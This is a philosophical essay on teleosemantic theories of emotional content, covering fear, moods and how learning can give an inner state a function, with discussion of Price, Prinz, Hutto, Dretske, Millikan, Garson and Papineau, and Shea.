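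Price's distinction depends on there being states that only describe. Marc Artiga (2014), in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if simple representations always describe and direct at once, then the core claims of teleosemantics imply that every representation does. In that case, having a directive part would not distinguish fear from a belief about the weather. Price can avoid this conclusion because on her account the simplest signals have no directive part.

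### Fear, panic and apprehension

Price uses the same method to distinguish emotions from moods. In one of her examples, Annie comes home in an irritable mood, and her colleague Bill rings with a question about work. She snaps at him and slams the phone down. Her anger represents Bill as having done something offensive, and it directs her to stop him from doing it again by intimidating or attacking him. Her irritable mood only made her quicker to notice an offence and become angry, without directing her to do anything. So Price suggests that the state behind the mood has only descriptive content, roughly that people are more likely than usual to be offensive in the near future.

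This gives a third option for moods, besides denying them content and taking them to be about the whole world. It also explains how an irritable mood can be wrong. If Annie is irritable because she is expecting a call from her father, with whom she gets on badly, her mood may be accurate, but if the cause is too much coffee, it is probably an illusion. Price accepts that moods may be illusory most of the time.

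Price admits that it is hard to establish that moods have this function, but her account has testable consequences. Another of her characters, Dannie, wakes at night in a panic and cannot say what she is afraid of. According to Price, Dannie's panic represents a threat that is already present, leaves its nature unspecified, and still directs her to escape injury. An apprehensive mood represents only that a threat is more likely than usual. Dannie should therefore have an urge to run or hide, while an apprehensive person should be alert without that urge. If moods were just milder and more general emotions, as Goldie and Robert Solomon think, both states should bring some urge to escape, or neither should. Price cites some evidence that people in objectless panic have a strong urge to flee. This would fit her account, but it concerns only panic, and a rival theory might explain the missing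 urge in moods differently.

### When the response changes

The walker who learns to stand still has the same goal as when he runs, which is to avoid a bite. So on Price's theory, the descriptive part of his fear would stay the same, and the directive part would include a new means to that goal.

Suppose instead that he becomes a snake collector, and his racing heart at the sight of a snake now prompts him to reach for a bag. This behaviour succeeds when there is a snake worth catching. If years of practice gave the state the function of guiding this behaviour, it would come to represent an opportunity, even though the same things still set it off. We might then hesitate to call it fear, which seems the right result. So new behaviour changes the descriptive content of an emotion only if it serves a new end.

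The volume's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* questions whether the whole content belongs to the appraisal. Perhaps the appraisal only represents the cat as threatening, and the systems that use it then form commands to run or hide. If so, a person who learned a new way of dealing with threats would acquire a new command, but the appraisal would stay the same.

Price could reply that the appraisal starts the search for a response, and that its function is to get a threatened person to safety, not just to register the threat. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the appraisal contains the command. A fire alarm also has the function of getting people out of a building, yet one could say that it only indicates a fire, and that people leave because they want to live. The choice between the two descriptions may depend on how the brain is organised. If brain damage could leave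 someone able to register threats but with no tendency to act on them, that would favour the reviewer's division.

Robert Cummins and his colleagues, in the same volume, reject the idea that content depends on use. A map still represents the heights of the hills when someone who can't read contour lines uses it to find the way north. They call this unexploited content and think brains contain a great deal of it. They argue that a brain state must carry useful content before selection can favour it for doing so. On their view, learning a new response would let the walker use what his fear already represented.

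The map example is weaker than it looks, because the map represents heights thanks to its makers' intentions. Without those intentions, a map that nobody has yet used would only carry information about heights, as smoke carries information about fire. As the reviewer says, it is not clear how such information could explain misrepresentation.

### Representing a danger as something to avoid

Price says little about the body. Rebekka Hufendiek's *Embodied Emotions* (2016) combines the idea that emotions both describe and direct with Prinz's view that they consist in bodily reactions. Hufendiek mainly objects that Prinz separates the two roles, since in his theory the bodily perception represents the danger and the valence marker moves the person to act. The marker evaluates the fear rather than, say, the snake that caused it. Hufendiek points out that the bodily perception on its own then involves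 no evaluation, so it is odd to call it an appraisal.

She thinks Prinz separates perception from evaluation because he does not want to say that there are good and bad things in the world for emotions to represent. But danger and loss are already evaluative notions. It is hard to see why someone who represents something as dangerous to themselves would need a further step to register that it is bad.

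People sometimes enjoy fear, which gives some support to Prinz's separation of the representation of danger from the wish to end it. A passenger on a roller coaster may want more fear, which would make sense if the two were distinct states. Hufendiek could answer that the passenger still grips the bar and braces, so the fear directs the body to avoid harm, and that the enjoyment is a response to the ride as a whole.

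In the Brains Blog's *Embodied Action-Oriented Emotions*, Hufendiek summarises her theory. The bodily reactions in an emotion, such as a rise in blood pressure and a tightening of the muscles, prepare the person for action and partly make up the representation. An angry person therefore represents an offence as something to fight, or in her phrase an "offense-to-fight". Fear represents a thing as dangerous and as something to avoid. In her account, emotions represent affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the possibilities of action that a thing offers a creature, such as sitting on a chair.

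On this view, fear is mistaken when no danger is present. Hufendiek thinks functions explain this kind of error well, but she doubts that they explain every way an emotion can go wrong. For example, it makes no sense to envy oneself. A teleosemanticist can say that envy has the function of responding to other people's advantages, but this makes self-envy sound like a malfunction that might occasionally happen, whereas Hufendiek thinks the nature of envy rules it out. This is a good reason not to expect functions to explain everything we mean by calling an emotion inappropriate.

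Learning on the response side matters more for Hufendiek than for Price. Hufendiek calls emotions skills and compares them to an infant's ability to hold up its head, which takes a lot of practice but no instruction. People acquire habits of breathing and posture that vary with their surroundings and shape their later emotional responses. Because bodily reactions partly make up the representation, the walker's training would presumably change his fear itself. The snake would still be a danger to avoid, but he would represent it as a danger to keep still in front of.

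### Possibilities for action without representation

Prinz later moved in the same direction. Shargel and Prinz (2017), in *An Enactivist Theory of Emotional Content*, gave up Prinz's 2004 account because of the problem of arbitrary symbols. They proposed instead that an emotion gets its content from the possibilities for action that its bodily changes create. A frightened body is ready to run, so running becomes possible and pressing in a way it was not before. On this view, the bodily state does not stand for danger. If so, a new bodily response should always bring new content, even when it serves the same purpose as an old one.

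It is harder to see how an emotion of this kind could be mistaken. A frightened body is ready to run whether or not there is a danger, so the possibility of running exists whenever the fear does. Vogelmann (2024), in *Enactive Evaluative Sentimentalism*, faces a version of this problem in defending the related view that emotions are perceptions of affordances and don't represent anything. If someone is afraid of a small dog but judges it to be harmless, the fear and the judgement seem to conflict. Yet the dog does offer the possibility of running away, just as it offers the possibility of picking it up.

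Vogelmann's solution is that a frightened person perceives running away as relevant, and that this reflects a concern for life and limb. The concern explains why the dog appears dangerous rather than disgusting, since one might also keep away from something disgusting. Vogelmann imagines seeing a large, angry animal from a distance. While it is awake, one feels the need to keep away. Once a colleague has anaesthetised it, one feels free to approach and study it. The urge to keep away disappears with the threat, which shows that the concern was about injury and not contamination.

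On this view, learning a new response to an animal need not change how one sees it. Running, hiding and keeping watch can all be ways of seeing an animal as dangerous, because they serve the same concern. So the walker who stands still sees the snake as dangerous, just as he did before. He would come to see it as something to put in a bag only if a different concern took over. Vogelmann and Price disagree about whether fear represents anything, but on both theories the same kind of learning would matter.

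Vogelmann also objects to representational theories. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they convey nothing to someone who can't read them. Similarly, if fear is a symbol of danger, it cannot make a snake seem dangerous to an animal that doesn't know what the symbol means. This objection seems mistaken. A bee watching another bee's dance doesn't need to know what the dance means, because it has a system that uses the dance to fly in the right direction. An animal doesn't have to interpret its own fear either, so long as the fear makes it act as danger requires.

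The objection is stronger against theories that give behaviour no role in determining content. Vogelmann applies it to Andrea Scarantino, who holds that emotions both represent a concern and motivate action, but takes his account of how they represent it from Prinz. On this theory, the walker's training could change what his fear moves him to do but not what it represents.

### Directed at danger but not about it

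In *Truly Enactive Emotion* (2012), Daniel Hutto agrees with Prinz that evolution equipped people to respond to dangers and losses, and that this is why fear is directed at dangers. But he denies that fear represents danger in the sense of having content that could be true or false. He calls his view teleosemiotics, which is teleosemantics without the claim about content.

According to Hutto, the states that teleosemantic theories describe have three features: certain things reliably cause them, they tend to produce certain effects, and selection favoured them for both reasons. Such a state has the function of guiding a creature's responses to things of a certain kind. Hutto thinks a representation needs a different function, that of presenting things as being a certain way, and that the three features do not provide it. He finds support in Peter Godfrey-Smith, a former advocate of teleosemantics,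 who thinks selection creates a real relation between creatures and things in the world, but that this relation also occurs in many cases without representation.

On this view, fear without danger is still a failure, because the response does not serve its function. But the failure is more like a tool not working than a report being false.

Hutto also identifies how an emotion feels with how the creature is disposed to respond. If the walker's whole pattern of response changed, his fear would feel different. But for Hutto, the target of the fear depends on what set the walker up to respond this way, so a new response to the old triggers would not by itself give his fear a new target.

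Hutto considers Matthew Ratcliffe's objection that both versions apply to far too many things. Pupils widen when the light fades, and this response has the right history, but it seems absurd to say that a wide pupil is about darkness. Ratcliffe doubts that an account covering both smoke alarms and people can tell us much about emotional experience. Hutto replies that the account is only a general scheme, and that human emotions differ from the responses of simpler things in what triggers them and what they lead to.

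A consumer-side theorist can add that a pupil's widening is itself the response, and that no further system uses it as a signal of darkness. The same goes for salivation, which Schroeter and colleagues used as an example of a fitting response that represents nothing. Saliva helps digestion through its chemistry, not by corresponding to the presence of food. Fear does seem to work as a signal, since other systems use it to select between running and hiding.

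### Can a function make a state true or false?

Hutto developed his argument further with Erik Myin, and Mann and Pain reply to the joint version. They separate two demands within it, that a state with content must be capable of being true or false, and that it must represent a thing in a particular way, or under a particular guise. For example, someone can believe that Clark Kent is in the room without believing that Superman is, although they are the same man.

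Mann and Pain accept the first demand and argue that Millikan's theory meets it. Hutto and Myin assume that a teleosemantic theory starts with a correlation, like that between a tree's rings and its age, and then adds a function. Mann and Pain admit that the theories of Dretske and Neander work roughly this way and may be open to the objection. But Millikan starts with the receiver. On her theory, a signal is supposed to correspond to whatever must hold for the receiver to do its job in the way it was designed to, whether or not the signal is well correlated with it. A bee's dance that points to an empty field fails to correspond to anything, which explains why the bees that follow it come back with nothing.

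If this is right, then Prinz's 2004 theory, which he based on Dretske, is more vulnerable to Hutto's argument than Price's theory is. Hutto could still insist that failing to correspond is different from being false. But we explain human mistakes in much the same way. The walker who ran from a rope wasted his effort because his fear occurred as if there were danger when there was none. It is not obvious what more a false representation of danger would have to do. The disagreement is then largely about how much "content" should require, and Hutto's stricter use of the word doesn't remove the kind of error that teleosemantic theories set out to explain.

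The frog example also bears on the second demand. Hutto and Myin, following Jerry Fodor, argue that natural selection does not distinguish between different descriptions of the same thing. If the flies that fed the frog's ancestors were also the small dark things that fed them, then selection for catching flies was also selection for catching small dark things. So, on their view, nothing in biology could determine whether the frog represents its prey as flies or as small dark things.

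Mann and Pain reply that a theory of content doesn't need guises. Philosophers introduced them mainly to explain cases like Superman's, which Millikan explains without them. Emotions provide similar cases, as when a woman is afraid of the masked man at the door but not of her brother, because she doesn't know they are the same person. Her thoughts can account for the difference, since she thinks of him in one way as a stranger and in another as her brother. The fear that goes with the first way of thinking only has to represent a threat.

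Consumer-side theories solve only part of the indeterminacy problem. They imply that the frog's state represents food rather than a small dark thing, because snapping at a small dark pellet doesn't feed the frog. Similarly, they imply that fear represents danger rather than a snake, because running from a harmless grass snake achieves nothing. They can't distinguish between descriptions that would be correct in exactly the same cases, such as "a danger" and "something that will injure me unless I avoid it". For fear, this matters little, because the same fears are mistaken under both descriptions.

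## When learning gives an inner state a function

Consumer-side theories allow the walker's training to change what his fear represents, but only if learning can give his new response a function. Many changes during an animal's life don't create functions. Loud concerts leave some musicians slightly deaf, for example, but their deafness has no function. We therefore need to know what must be true of a change for it to give something a function.

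Three kinds of learning make useful test cases. In imprinting, a newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, normally its mother, and then keeps following that individual. In classical conditioning, a dog that hears a bell before each meal starts to salivate at the bell. This works by mere pairing, since the food arrives whatever the dog does. In operant conditioning, or trial and error, the reward depends on what the animal does, as when a rat that gets food by pressing a lever presses it more often. Most accounts of learned functions agree that the rat's learning produces one, but they disagree about the gosling and the dog.

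### Formed by meeting dogs

On the simplest account, what a state represents depends on how it formed. In Prinz's version, a person's concept of dogs represents dogs because encounters with dogs caused it to form.

Dretske at first held a stricter view of this kind. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he identified the content of a belief with the kind of information that a brain structure had developed during learning to carry. On this view, information, like indication, requires a probability of 1, so a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain.

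Dretske's first reason for rejecting a probability threshold of 0.9 is that a signal could then carry two pieces of information without carrying their combination. Suppose that, given some signal, the probability that an animal is brown is 0.91 and the probability that it is a dog is also 0.91. If these are independent, the probability that it is a brown dog is only about 0.83, so the signal would carry the information that the animal is brown and the information that it is a dog, but not the information that it is a brown dog. He also points out that information could be lost in copying, since a good copy of a good copy might fall below the threshold even though neither step did.

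Dretske separated learning from later use to leave room for error. While a child is learning, one of her brain states comes to carry the information that a dog is present. Afterwards the same kind of state can occur without a dog, and then she has a false belief.

Jerry Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period. Children don't finish learning about dogs on a particular day. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, adds that experts go on improving for decades. Fodor also argued that separating the learning period from what follows would not help even if we could find the boundary. Suppose that a week after a child's parents stop correcting her, a fox at dusk sets off the state she acquired while learning about dogs. A fox would presumably have set it off during the lessons too, if one had walked past. In that case the state only ever guaranteed "a dog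 or a fox", so the fox at dusk causes no error.

Prinz can answer the point about the fox, because his account depends on what actually caused the concept to form rather than on what would have caused it. But the account gives too much weight to the earliest encounters. If the first "dog" in a child's life was really a tame fox, her concept would represent foxes, and she would misclassify every spaniel she met afterwards. The account also does not solve the indeterminacy problem, since every dog the child met was also a mammal and a pet.

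What happens to a concept after it forms seems to matter more than what formed it. Garson and Papineau describe a suggestion of Millikan's about how this works. Suppose that candyfloss and fibreglass insulation both set off the same new concept in someone. He eats some candyfloss and concludes that the stuff is sweet, then later eats some fibreglass and concludes that it is not. Because he has contradicted himself, he drops the concept or splits it in two. On this view, people keep the concepts that track one thing consistently, and a concept's function depends on why they kept it. The child who started with a tame fox would get a concept of dogs after enough corrections. Garson and Papineau don't commit themselves to the details.

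### A rat, a light and a lever

Dretske takes a similar approach in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), where he asks how a state comes to control a movement and calls this process recruitment.

The account relies on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate it with a friend's garage door that opens by itself when the day gets hot. The triggering cause is the heat, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. A structuring cause explains why the system has the connections it has, such as why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. In this case, the friend may have found that opening the door cools the house.

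Dretske thinks that learning can supply structuring causes without anyone's intentions. He uses the case of a rat in a box with a light and a lever:

1. When the light comes on (condition F), some state C occurs in the rat's brain. At first, C has no effect on the lever.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever (movement M) while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing the lever in the dark brings nothing.
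3. The reward strengthens the connection between C and M, so C starts to cause pressing.
4. C gained this control, when the rat's other states did not, because C indicates that the light is on. Dretske concludes that C now has the function of indicating the light, and therefore represents that the light is on.

The fourth step is necessary. If an experimenter chose a brain state at random and used an electrode to connect it to the rat's paw, that state would also cause pressing. But what it indicated would not explain the connection, so on Dretske's account the state would represent nothing new.

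The formation account explains little about this rat. C already occurred in response to the light before the training, so the training taught the rat what to do about the light but formed no new detector.

When Lockery and Stich wrote, the best evidence on whether brains work this way came from *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches a fleshy spout called the siphon. Each of its siphon sensory neurons responds to touch on a particular region. After experimenters paired activity in one of these neurons with a shock to the tail, that neuron produced a stronger withdrawal, while an unpaired neuron did not. So a state did gain control of a movement because of what it indicated, although the training strengthened an existing connection from the sensory neuron to the motor neuron and did not make a new one.

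This was mere pairing, however, since the shock came whatever the slug did. Lockery and Stich argue that pairing still fits Dretske's pattern, because in both kinds of conditioning, what a state indicates explains why it gained control of behavior. They are right about the pattern, but the rat's pressing produced the food that strengthened the connection, while the slug's withdrawal produced no such reward. This difference matters a great deal if functions depend on effects.

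The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories describes an earlier reason Dretske had for thinking that learning is important. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up to their deaths. This is an error only if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free conditions and not just magnetic north, and the bacteria's evolution seems compatible with either. In 1986, Dretske proposed that if an animal can learn any number of new signs for the same thing, there is no fixed list of signs for its state to represent, so the state must represent the thing itself. It's doubtful whether this works, and it would mean that innate perceptual states have no determinate content. By 1988, Dretske seems to have given up learning as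 a general requirement for determinate content, but he still thought that a state needs a history of learning if its content is to explain behaviour.

### Which condition explains the recruitment?

Dretske assumes that we can pick out one condition whose indication explains why C gained control. Stich (1990) doubts this in *Building Belief*. In his version of the box, the experimenter closes a switch that turns on the light and also closes a second switch, which connects the lever to the food dispenser. C therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, that the laboratory has electricity, that the experimenter is in, and that pressing the lever will produce food. Stich is willing to rule out the electricity but sees no principled way to choose among the rest.

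He thinks the same problem arises in ordinary life. A dog called Fido has an owner, Clyde, who beats him when drunk. Clyde also fumbles with the door lock when he is drunk, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. Does Fido's state represent the sound, Clyde's drunkenness, Clyde's bad mood, or the beating Fido will get if he stays upstairs?

We can shorten these lists by asking what would have changed the learning. A rat in a box that ran on a battery would have learned the same thing, so the city's power supply is irrelevant. If the light had come on without connecting the lever, the rat would not have learned to press. If the lever had worked without the light, C would not have been active to take part in the learning. Two conditions remain, that the light is on and that pressing will bring food. A producer-side theory would assign the first as C's content,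 and a consumer-side theory would assign the second. We therefore face the same choice as we did with the frog's evolution, and Stich has not found a problem peculiar to learned functions.

The choice affects whether a state counts as false. Suppose the experimenter unplugs the dispenser but leaves the light working, so the rat presses and gets nothing. On the producer-side view, the rat has correctly detected the light and is merely unlucky, whereas on the consumer-side view its state is false.

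Lockery and Stich also discuss birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies. Most monarchs contain a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they feed on, but a few contain none. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but are harmless. The bird learned only from foul-tasting monarchs, so by Dretske's reasoning its state should represent only those. Lockery and Stich find this implausible because the bird can't tell a foul monarch from a harmless one. Similarly, if the lever produced food only sometimes when the light was on, the rat's state would have to represent only the flashes during which it did. But if the bird's state represents everything the bird can't tell apart from a foul monarch, it also represents viceroys, so the bird is never mistaken.

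I don't think it is so implausible that the state represents only the foul monarchs. A theory that allows for error can't require creatures to be able to tell their errors from their successes. A bird that avoids a viceroy makes a mistake it has no way of noticing. The rat keeps pressing because C causes pressing whether or not food is coming, and pressing brings food often enough to maintain the habit. Lockery and Stich are more convincing when they say that such states are a poor model for human beliefs. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry without believing that his mother would be, and nothing in a rat's training corresponds to that distinction.

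A more basic problem with Dretske's account is that it doesn't fit what operant conditioning does. The reward follows a movement and strengthens C's tendency to produce that movement. A selected-effects function is always an effect, but indicating the light is a relation between C and its causes, and C stood in that relation before the training. As Stich complains, Dretske offers no analysis of functions to close this gap. On the standard analysis, the training gives C the function of causing the rat to press when pressing will work, and C has to indicate the right condition to perform this function well.

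### How reliable must an indicator be?

Buckner, drawing on Peter Godfrey-Smith's criticisms, presents Dretske with a dilemma about the word "indicate". On a strict reading, C indicates F only if C never occurs during learning without F. This narrows down what C could represent, because few conditions will have accompanied C every time. But C could then misrepresent only after the animal leaves the environment in which it learned. The strict reading is also unrealistic, because animals make mistakes while learning, and their surroundings are noisy and sometimes deceptive.

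On a looser reading, "indicate" means only that C makes F more likely, so animals can make mistakes at any time. But many conditions will pass this test at once, so the frog's problem returns. For example, the state that makes a bird peck might make a fly, some prey and a small dark speck all more likely. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, had already concluded that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, although he thought parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory.

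Stich has an example that makes the strict notion look even worse. He imagines a species of bird that lives all across one American state. Both monarchs and viceroys live at one end of the state, but viceroys gradually become rarer toward the other end, where there are only monarchs. A bird's avoidance state indicates monarchs at the monarch-only end and "a monarch or a viceroy" at the other, and there is no principled point where it changes.

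These are good reasons to abandon strict indication, which learning doesn't need. Suppose that pressing the lever takes a rat one unit of effort and that the food is worth ten. Pressing when the light comes on is then worthwhile if it brings food more than one time in ten. Dretske's arguments for a probability of 1 were mostly about what it takes to pass on knowledge, but a state can have a function without giving anyone knowledge.

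If only correlation can choose between the candidates, the looser notion leaves too many. Buckner says that reinforcement is sensitive only to how closely a stimulus correlates with reward, and that each of the bird's conditions correlates with it to some degree. But we can also ask why pecking was rewarding. As with the frog's snapping, the reason is that many of the specks were food. This favours "food" over "speck". It also makes the gradual disappearance of the viceroys unimportant, because a bird's avoidance depends on which butterflies made that bird ill, whatever else lives nearby. The drawback is that this explains content by the success of the behaviour, as consumer-side theories do, and no longer by Dretske's idea that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

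### Keeping some connections and losing others

If functions are effects that explain why something is there, then the connections between a rat's neurons are better candidates for learned functions than the neurons that detect things in its environment. Garson and Papineau develop this idea by imagining a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red things and another to blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. The rat eats a red thing and finds it nourishing, then tries a blue thing and gets nothing from it, so its brain keeps the connection from the "red" neuron and eliminates the other.

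The surviving connection now has the function of causing the rat to eat, because the connection survived by doing that. Garson and Papineau add that a function can include the circumstances for performing it. The pineal gland, for example, has the function of producing melatonin when the light dims. So activity in the surviving connection also has content. It represents that there is something edible on the consumer-side view, or something red on Neander's view. Either way, the rat represents something that its ancestors may never have encountered.

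Garson and Papineau cite neuroscience that is more recent than the work on the sea slug. Some midbrain neurons release dopamine when an animal gets an unexpected reward. One plausible hypothesis is that the dopamine strengthens whichever connections were active in producing the rewarded behaviour. Garson and Papineau admit that scientists understand this strengthening less well than the release of dopamine.

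One objection to calling this process selection is that a surviving connection in the brain need not leave copies of itself, as successful organisms do in natural selection. Garson and Papineau reply that copying is not essential. On their view, a trait's function is the effect that helped it in the past either to reproduce more than other traits in a population or to persist better than they did. They deny that new connections are descendants of older ones. A woman's first child may make her so happy that she decides to have a second, but this doesn't make the second child a copy of the first.

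Justine Kingsbury objects that persistence is far too common to give things functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet hardness isn't a function of rocks. Garson and Papineau give two replies. The first is that selection needs a population whose members affect each other's chances of persisting. The brain's connections compete in this way, but one rock's erosion makes no difference to its neighbours. The second is that selection can be cumulative, with each success becoming the basis for further competition, which doesn't happen with rocks on a beach.

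Garson and Papineau don't require cumulative selection. Newborn rats have several motor neurons connected to each muscle fibre, and after a few weeks only one remains connected. The winner typically makes no further connections, but Garson and Papineau still say it has acquired a function. Their account therefore relies on competition to avoid giving functions to rocks, and competition may not be enough. Suppose a stream swirls pebbles around in a hollow, and the hard ones outlast the soft ones by grinding them down. These pebbles affect each other's chances of lasting, so hardness would seem to have the function of grinding down other pebbles, which is hard to believe.

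Requiring competition in the brain may also be too strict. If a reward strengthened one of the rat's connections and left the others unchanged, no connection would have lost out. The rat would still have learned where its food is, and it would be odd to deny the strengthened connection a function. The pebble case seems to lack an animal that benefits from what the winning pebble does.

Another objection is that single connections are too small to represent anything. Rosa Cao argues that a nerve cell has access only to the chemicals reaching it from its neighbours, so its activity can't be about berries. Garson and Papineau reply that on a consumer-side theory its activity can be about berries, however little the cell has access to, because the eating that results succeeds only if something edible is there. They also allow that the function may belong to a long pathway or a large group of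 connections that the brain strengthens together.

### Functions inherited from evolved mechanisms

Perhaps learning only has to pass on functions that evolution created. Millikan's example is the chameleon, which has an evolved mechanism for matching its skin to its background. A chameleon placed on a new shade of yellow will turn that shade. Its colour then has the function of hiding it against that yellow, although no ancestor's skin ever did this. Millikan calls this a derived function, because it comes from the function of the mechanism that produced the colour. Similarly, if an animal's capacity to learn evolved to fit its behaviour to its surroundings, the states it acquires by learning inherit functions from that capacity.

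Derived functions are especially useful for explaining pairing. The dog's brain connects the bell with food because neurons that are active together become connected. Nothing strengthens the connection because of its effects. Garson and Papineau therefore accept that no selection takes place within the dog's lifetime, but they still think the dog represents something new, namely that food will follow the bell. Classical conditioning evolved to form associations that match whatever regularities an animal encounters, so this connection has the derived function of matching the regularity between bell and food.

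Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, is more cautious. He agrees that some learning mechanisms pass on precise functions. Human infants look at faces more than at other things, which helps them learn to recognise particular people. If an infant learns to recognise one woman without feedback, the new ability still has the function of tracking her, because the mechanism evolved to track individuals by their faces. But classical conditioning is a very general capacity. Shea thinks its function is only to track something useful that goes with a pattern in the input, so what a new association is supposed to track remains highly indeterminate until the animal uses it.

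The two views may be closer than they look. The dog can already represent food and respond to it suitably, and an association between the bell and food can get its content from these abilities. If an animal merely learns that one meaningless tone tends to follow another, no existing representation or response can supply the association's content, and Shea's caution seems right.

Garson and Papineau accept that saying the rat's learned states have derived functions usually gives the same result as saying that trial and error creates functions itself. They use addiction to separate the two descriptions. Drugs such as nicotine and cocaine directly cause high levels of dopamine, so the brain strengthens whatever behaviour led to taking the drug. They find it natural to say that the addict's learned behaviour has the function of getting the drug. But this can't be a derived function, since the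 learning mechanism evolved to reinforce behaviour that brings biological rewards, and the drug bypasses these. So selection within a lifetime must be able to create functions independently.

A defender of Millikan could reply that the drug makes the mechanism malfunction, so the addict's habit has no function, however purposeful it looks. This seems reasonable to me. The addict's case also makes it harder for Garson and Papineau to deal with my pebbles. They could exclude the pebbles by requiring a function to benefit an animal, but taking cocaine doesn't benefit the addict either. To exclude the pebbles and still say that the addict's habit has a function, they need some other restriction.

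### Outcomes that feedback makes stable

Shea supplies one. He starts from a broad definition of function by the philosopher Larry Wright, on which something has the function of doing F if it is there because it does F. This lets in too much. A leaking gas hose might keep leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes close enough to repair it, but poisoning people is not the hose's function. Shea's solution is to list the processes that count. An outcome that a system produces is one of its stabilised functions if producing it has done one of the following:

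- contributed to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it
- contributed, through learning from feedback, to this system's disposition to produce it
- helped this individual to survive, if it is an organism

The pebbles and the gas hose meet none of the three conditions. A learned habit of taking a drug seems to meet them all, since Shea doesn't require the feedback to be good for the learner. People will learn to press a key for points they can exchange for money, and we can explain their habit by the points without first explaining why people like money.

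A task function, the notion of function on which Shea bases content, has to be robust as well as stabilised. A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. His example is a squirrel stealing nuts from a bird feeder. It creeps along a thin branch in the wind, nearly falls, gets past a collar that should keep squirrels out, and reaches the nuts. By contrast, a ball that shakes all the time will get to the bottom of a rough crater from many starting points, but it isn't responding to anything. (Shea also counts what people design a machine to do as a task function, but he too sets this aside when explaining where content originally comes from.)

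Learning often produces robustness and stability together. People who put on goggles that shift everything they see 15 degrees to the left miss at first when they reach for a target. After repeated attempts they reach it again, and when they take the goggles off they miss in the opposite direction until they readjust. Their past successes and failures thus help explain both why their reaching succeeds and why it keeps succeeding when conditions change.

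Shea's example of a mountain chickadee, a small bird that hides food, shows that functions don't require evolution. The chickadee returns to her stores from many directions and in many conditions. Her ancestors survived by doing this, she has learned to do it, and it has kept her alive. Any one of these facts would be enough to make getting the food a stabilised function. So if a creature with no evolutionary past could learn from feedback, its behaviour could still acquire functions. Such a creature couldn't have Millikan's derived functions, because they always depend on an evolved mechanism.

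Shea's task functions belong to the outcomes of a whole system, not to single connections, and an inner state gets its content from its part in producing those outcomes. The rat's state C correlates with the light and with the lever being connected, which helps explain how the rat gets food. C's content therefore depends on its relation to conditions that matter for getting food, and C itself need not have been selected.

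Shea allows feedback other than reward for getting something right. A rat in a tank of water learns to swim to a hidden platform because failing to reach it is unpleasant. A monkey may improve because it got a little juice for a reach that was nearly right. In both cases the animal comes to produce the outcome partly because of what happened when it fell short. One episode of feedback can sometimes be enough. But Shea excludes accidents. If a pigeon happens to turn in a circle just before someone drops grain, it may turn in circles more often, but turning didn't produce the grain. On his view, even an action that did produce a benefit doesn't gain a function if nothing systematic connects the two.

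These accounts all base content on an animal's history, whereas Buckner bases it on how the animal's states would change with further learning. Many animals predict what will happen next, notice when they are wrong, and revise the state that led to the error. On his theory, a state represents whatever this kind of correction reliably tends to make it track more accurately over time. A child's concept that responds to both dogs and foxes would already represent dogs if correcting the errors she can notice would gradually stop it from responding to foxes. This explains well why early mistakes do not have to fix a concept's content, and it requires no boundary between learning and use.

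Shea argues that functions, at least, should not depend on the future. Almost any behaviour could turn out to be useful in some circumstances, so counting future benefits would produce too many functions. Future benefits also can't explain why an animal behaves as it does now. Buckner can reduce the first problem because he considers only what an animal's actual way of correcting itself would lead to. The second is harder to avoid. If a child runs from a fox today, the corrections she would make next year did not help cause her state or its connection to running. Her past corrections may have, and a backward-looking theory can include those.

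### Three kinds of learning compared

The accounts have the following implications for the three test cases. Each entry says whether the learning gives the animal a new function.

| Account | Imprinting | Mere pairing | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | Yes, to detect the individual that the gosling first saw | Yes, if pairing forms a new state | Not for the rat's light-state, which existed already |
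| Recruitment | Doubtful, since no reward or punishment selects the state | Yes, if Lockery and Stich are right about the pattern | Yes |
| Differential retention | No, unless connections compete through their effects | No | Yes |
| Derived functions | Yes | Yes | Yes, except when a drug or the like misleads the mechanism |
| Task functions | Yes, by way of evolution | Only a vague one until the animal uses the association | Yes, if the outcome is robust |

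Accounts that emphasise effects have the most trouble with imprinting, because a gosling doesn't try following several things and keep the habit that works. Even so, it would be strange to say that following its mother has no function. Derived functions explain this easily. The imprinting mechanism evolved to keep goslings close to their mothers, so the state it produces in a particular gosling has the function of keeping that gosling close to a particular goose.

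Imprinting also shows that an animal can learn the wrong thing or misapply what it has learned, and a theory of learned content should have room for both errors. The biologist Konrad Lorenz got newly hatched geese to follow him as though he were their mother. On the formation account, these goslings made no mistake, because Lorenz formed their state. They would be in error only if they later followed another man by mistake. The derived account also counts their attachment to Lorenz as an error. Their state was supposed to keep them near their mother, just as a chameleon's skin is still supposed to match a yellow wall when a strange lamp makes it turn green.

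Trial and error is the clearest case of learning that confers a function, because the accounts that disagree about pairing and imprinting agree about it. The exception is the formation account, which also does the least to explain why a state is supposed to do anything. A learned state, or its connection to behaviour, therefore gains a function if the animal kept or strengthened it because of an effect it had. That effect must have come about systematically, not by luck. This doesn't require copying, and I doubt that it requires competition.

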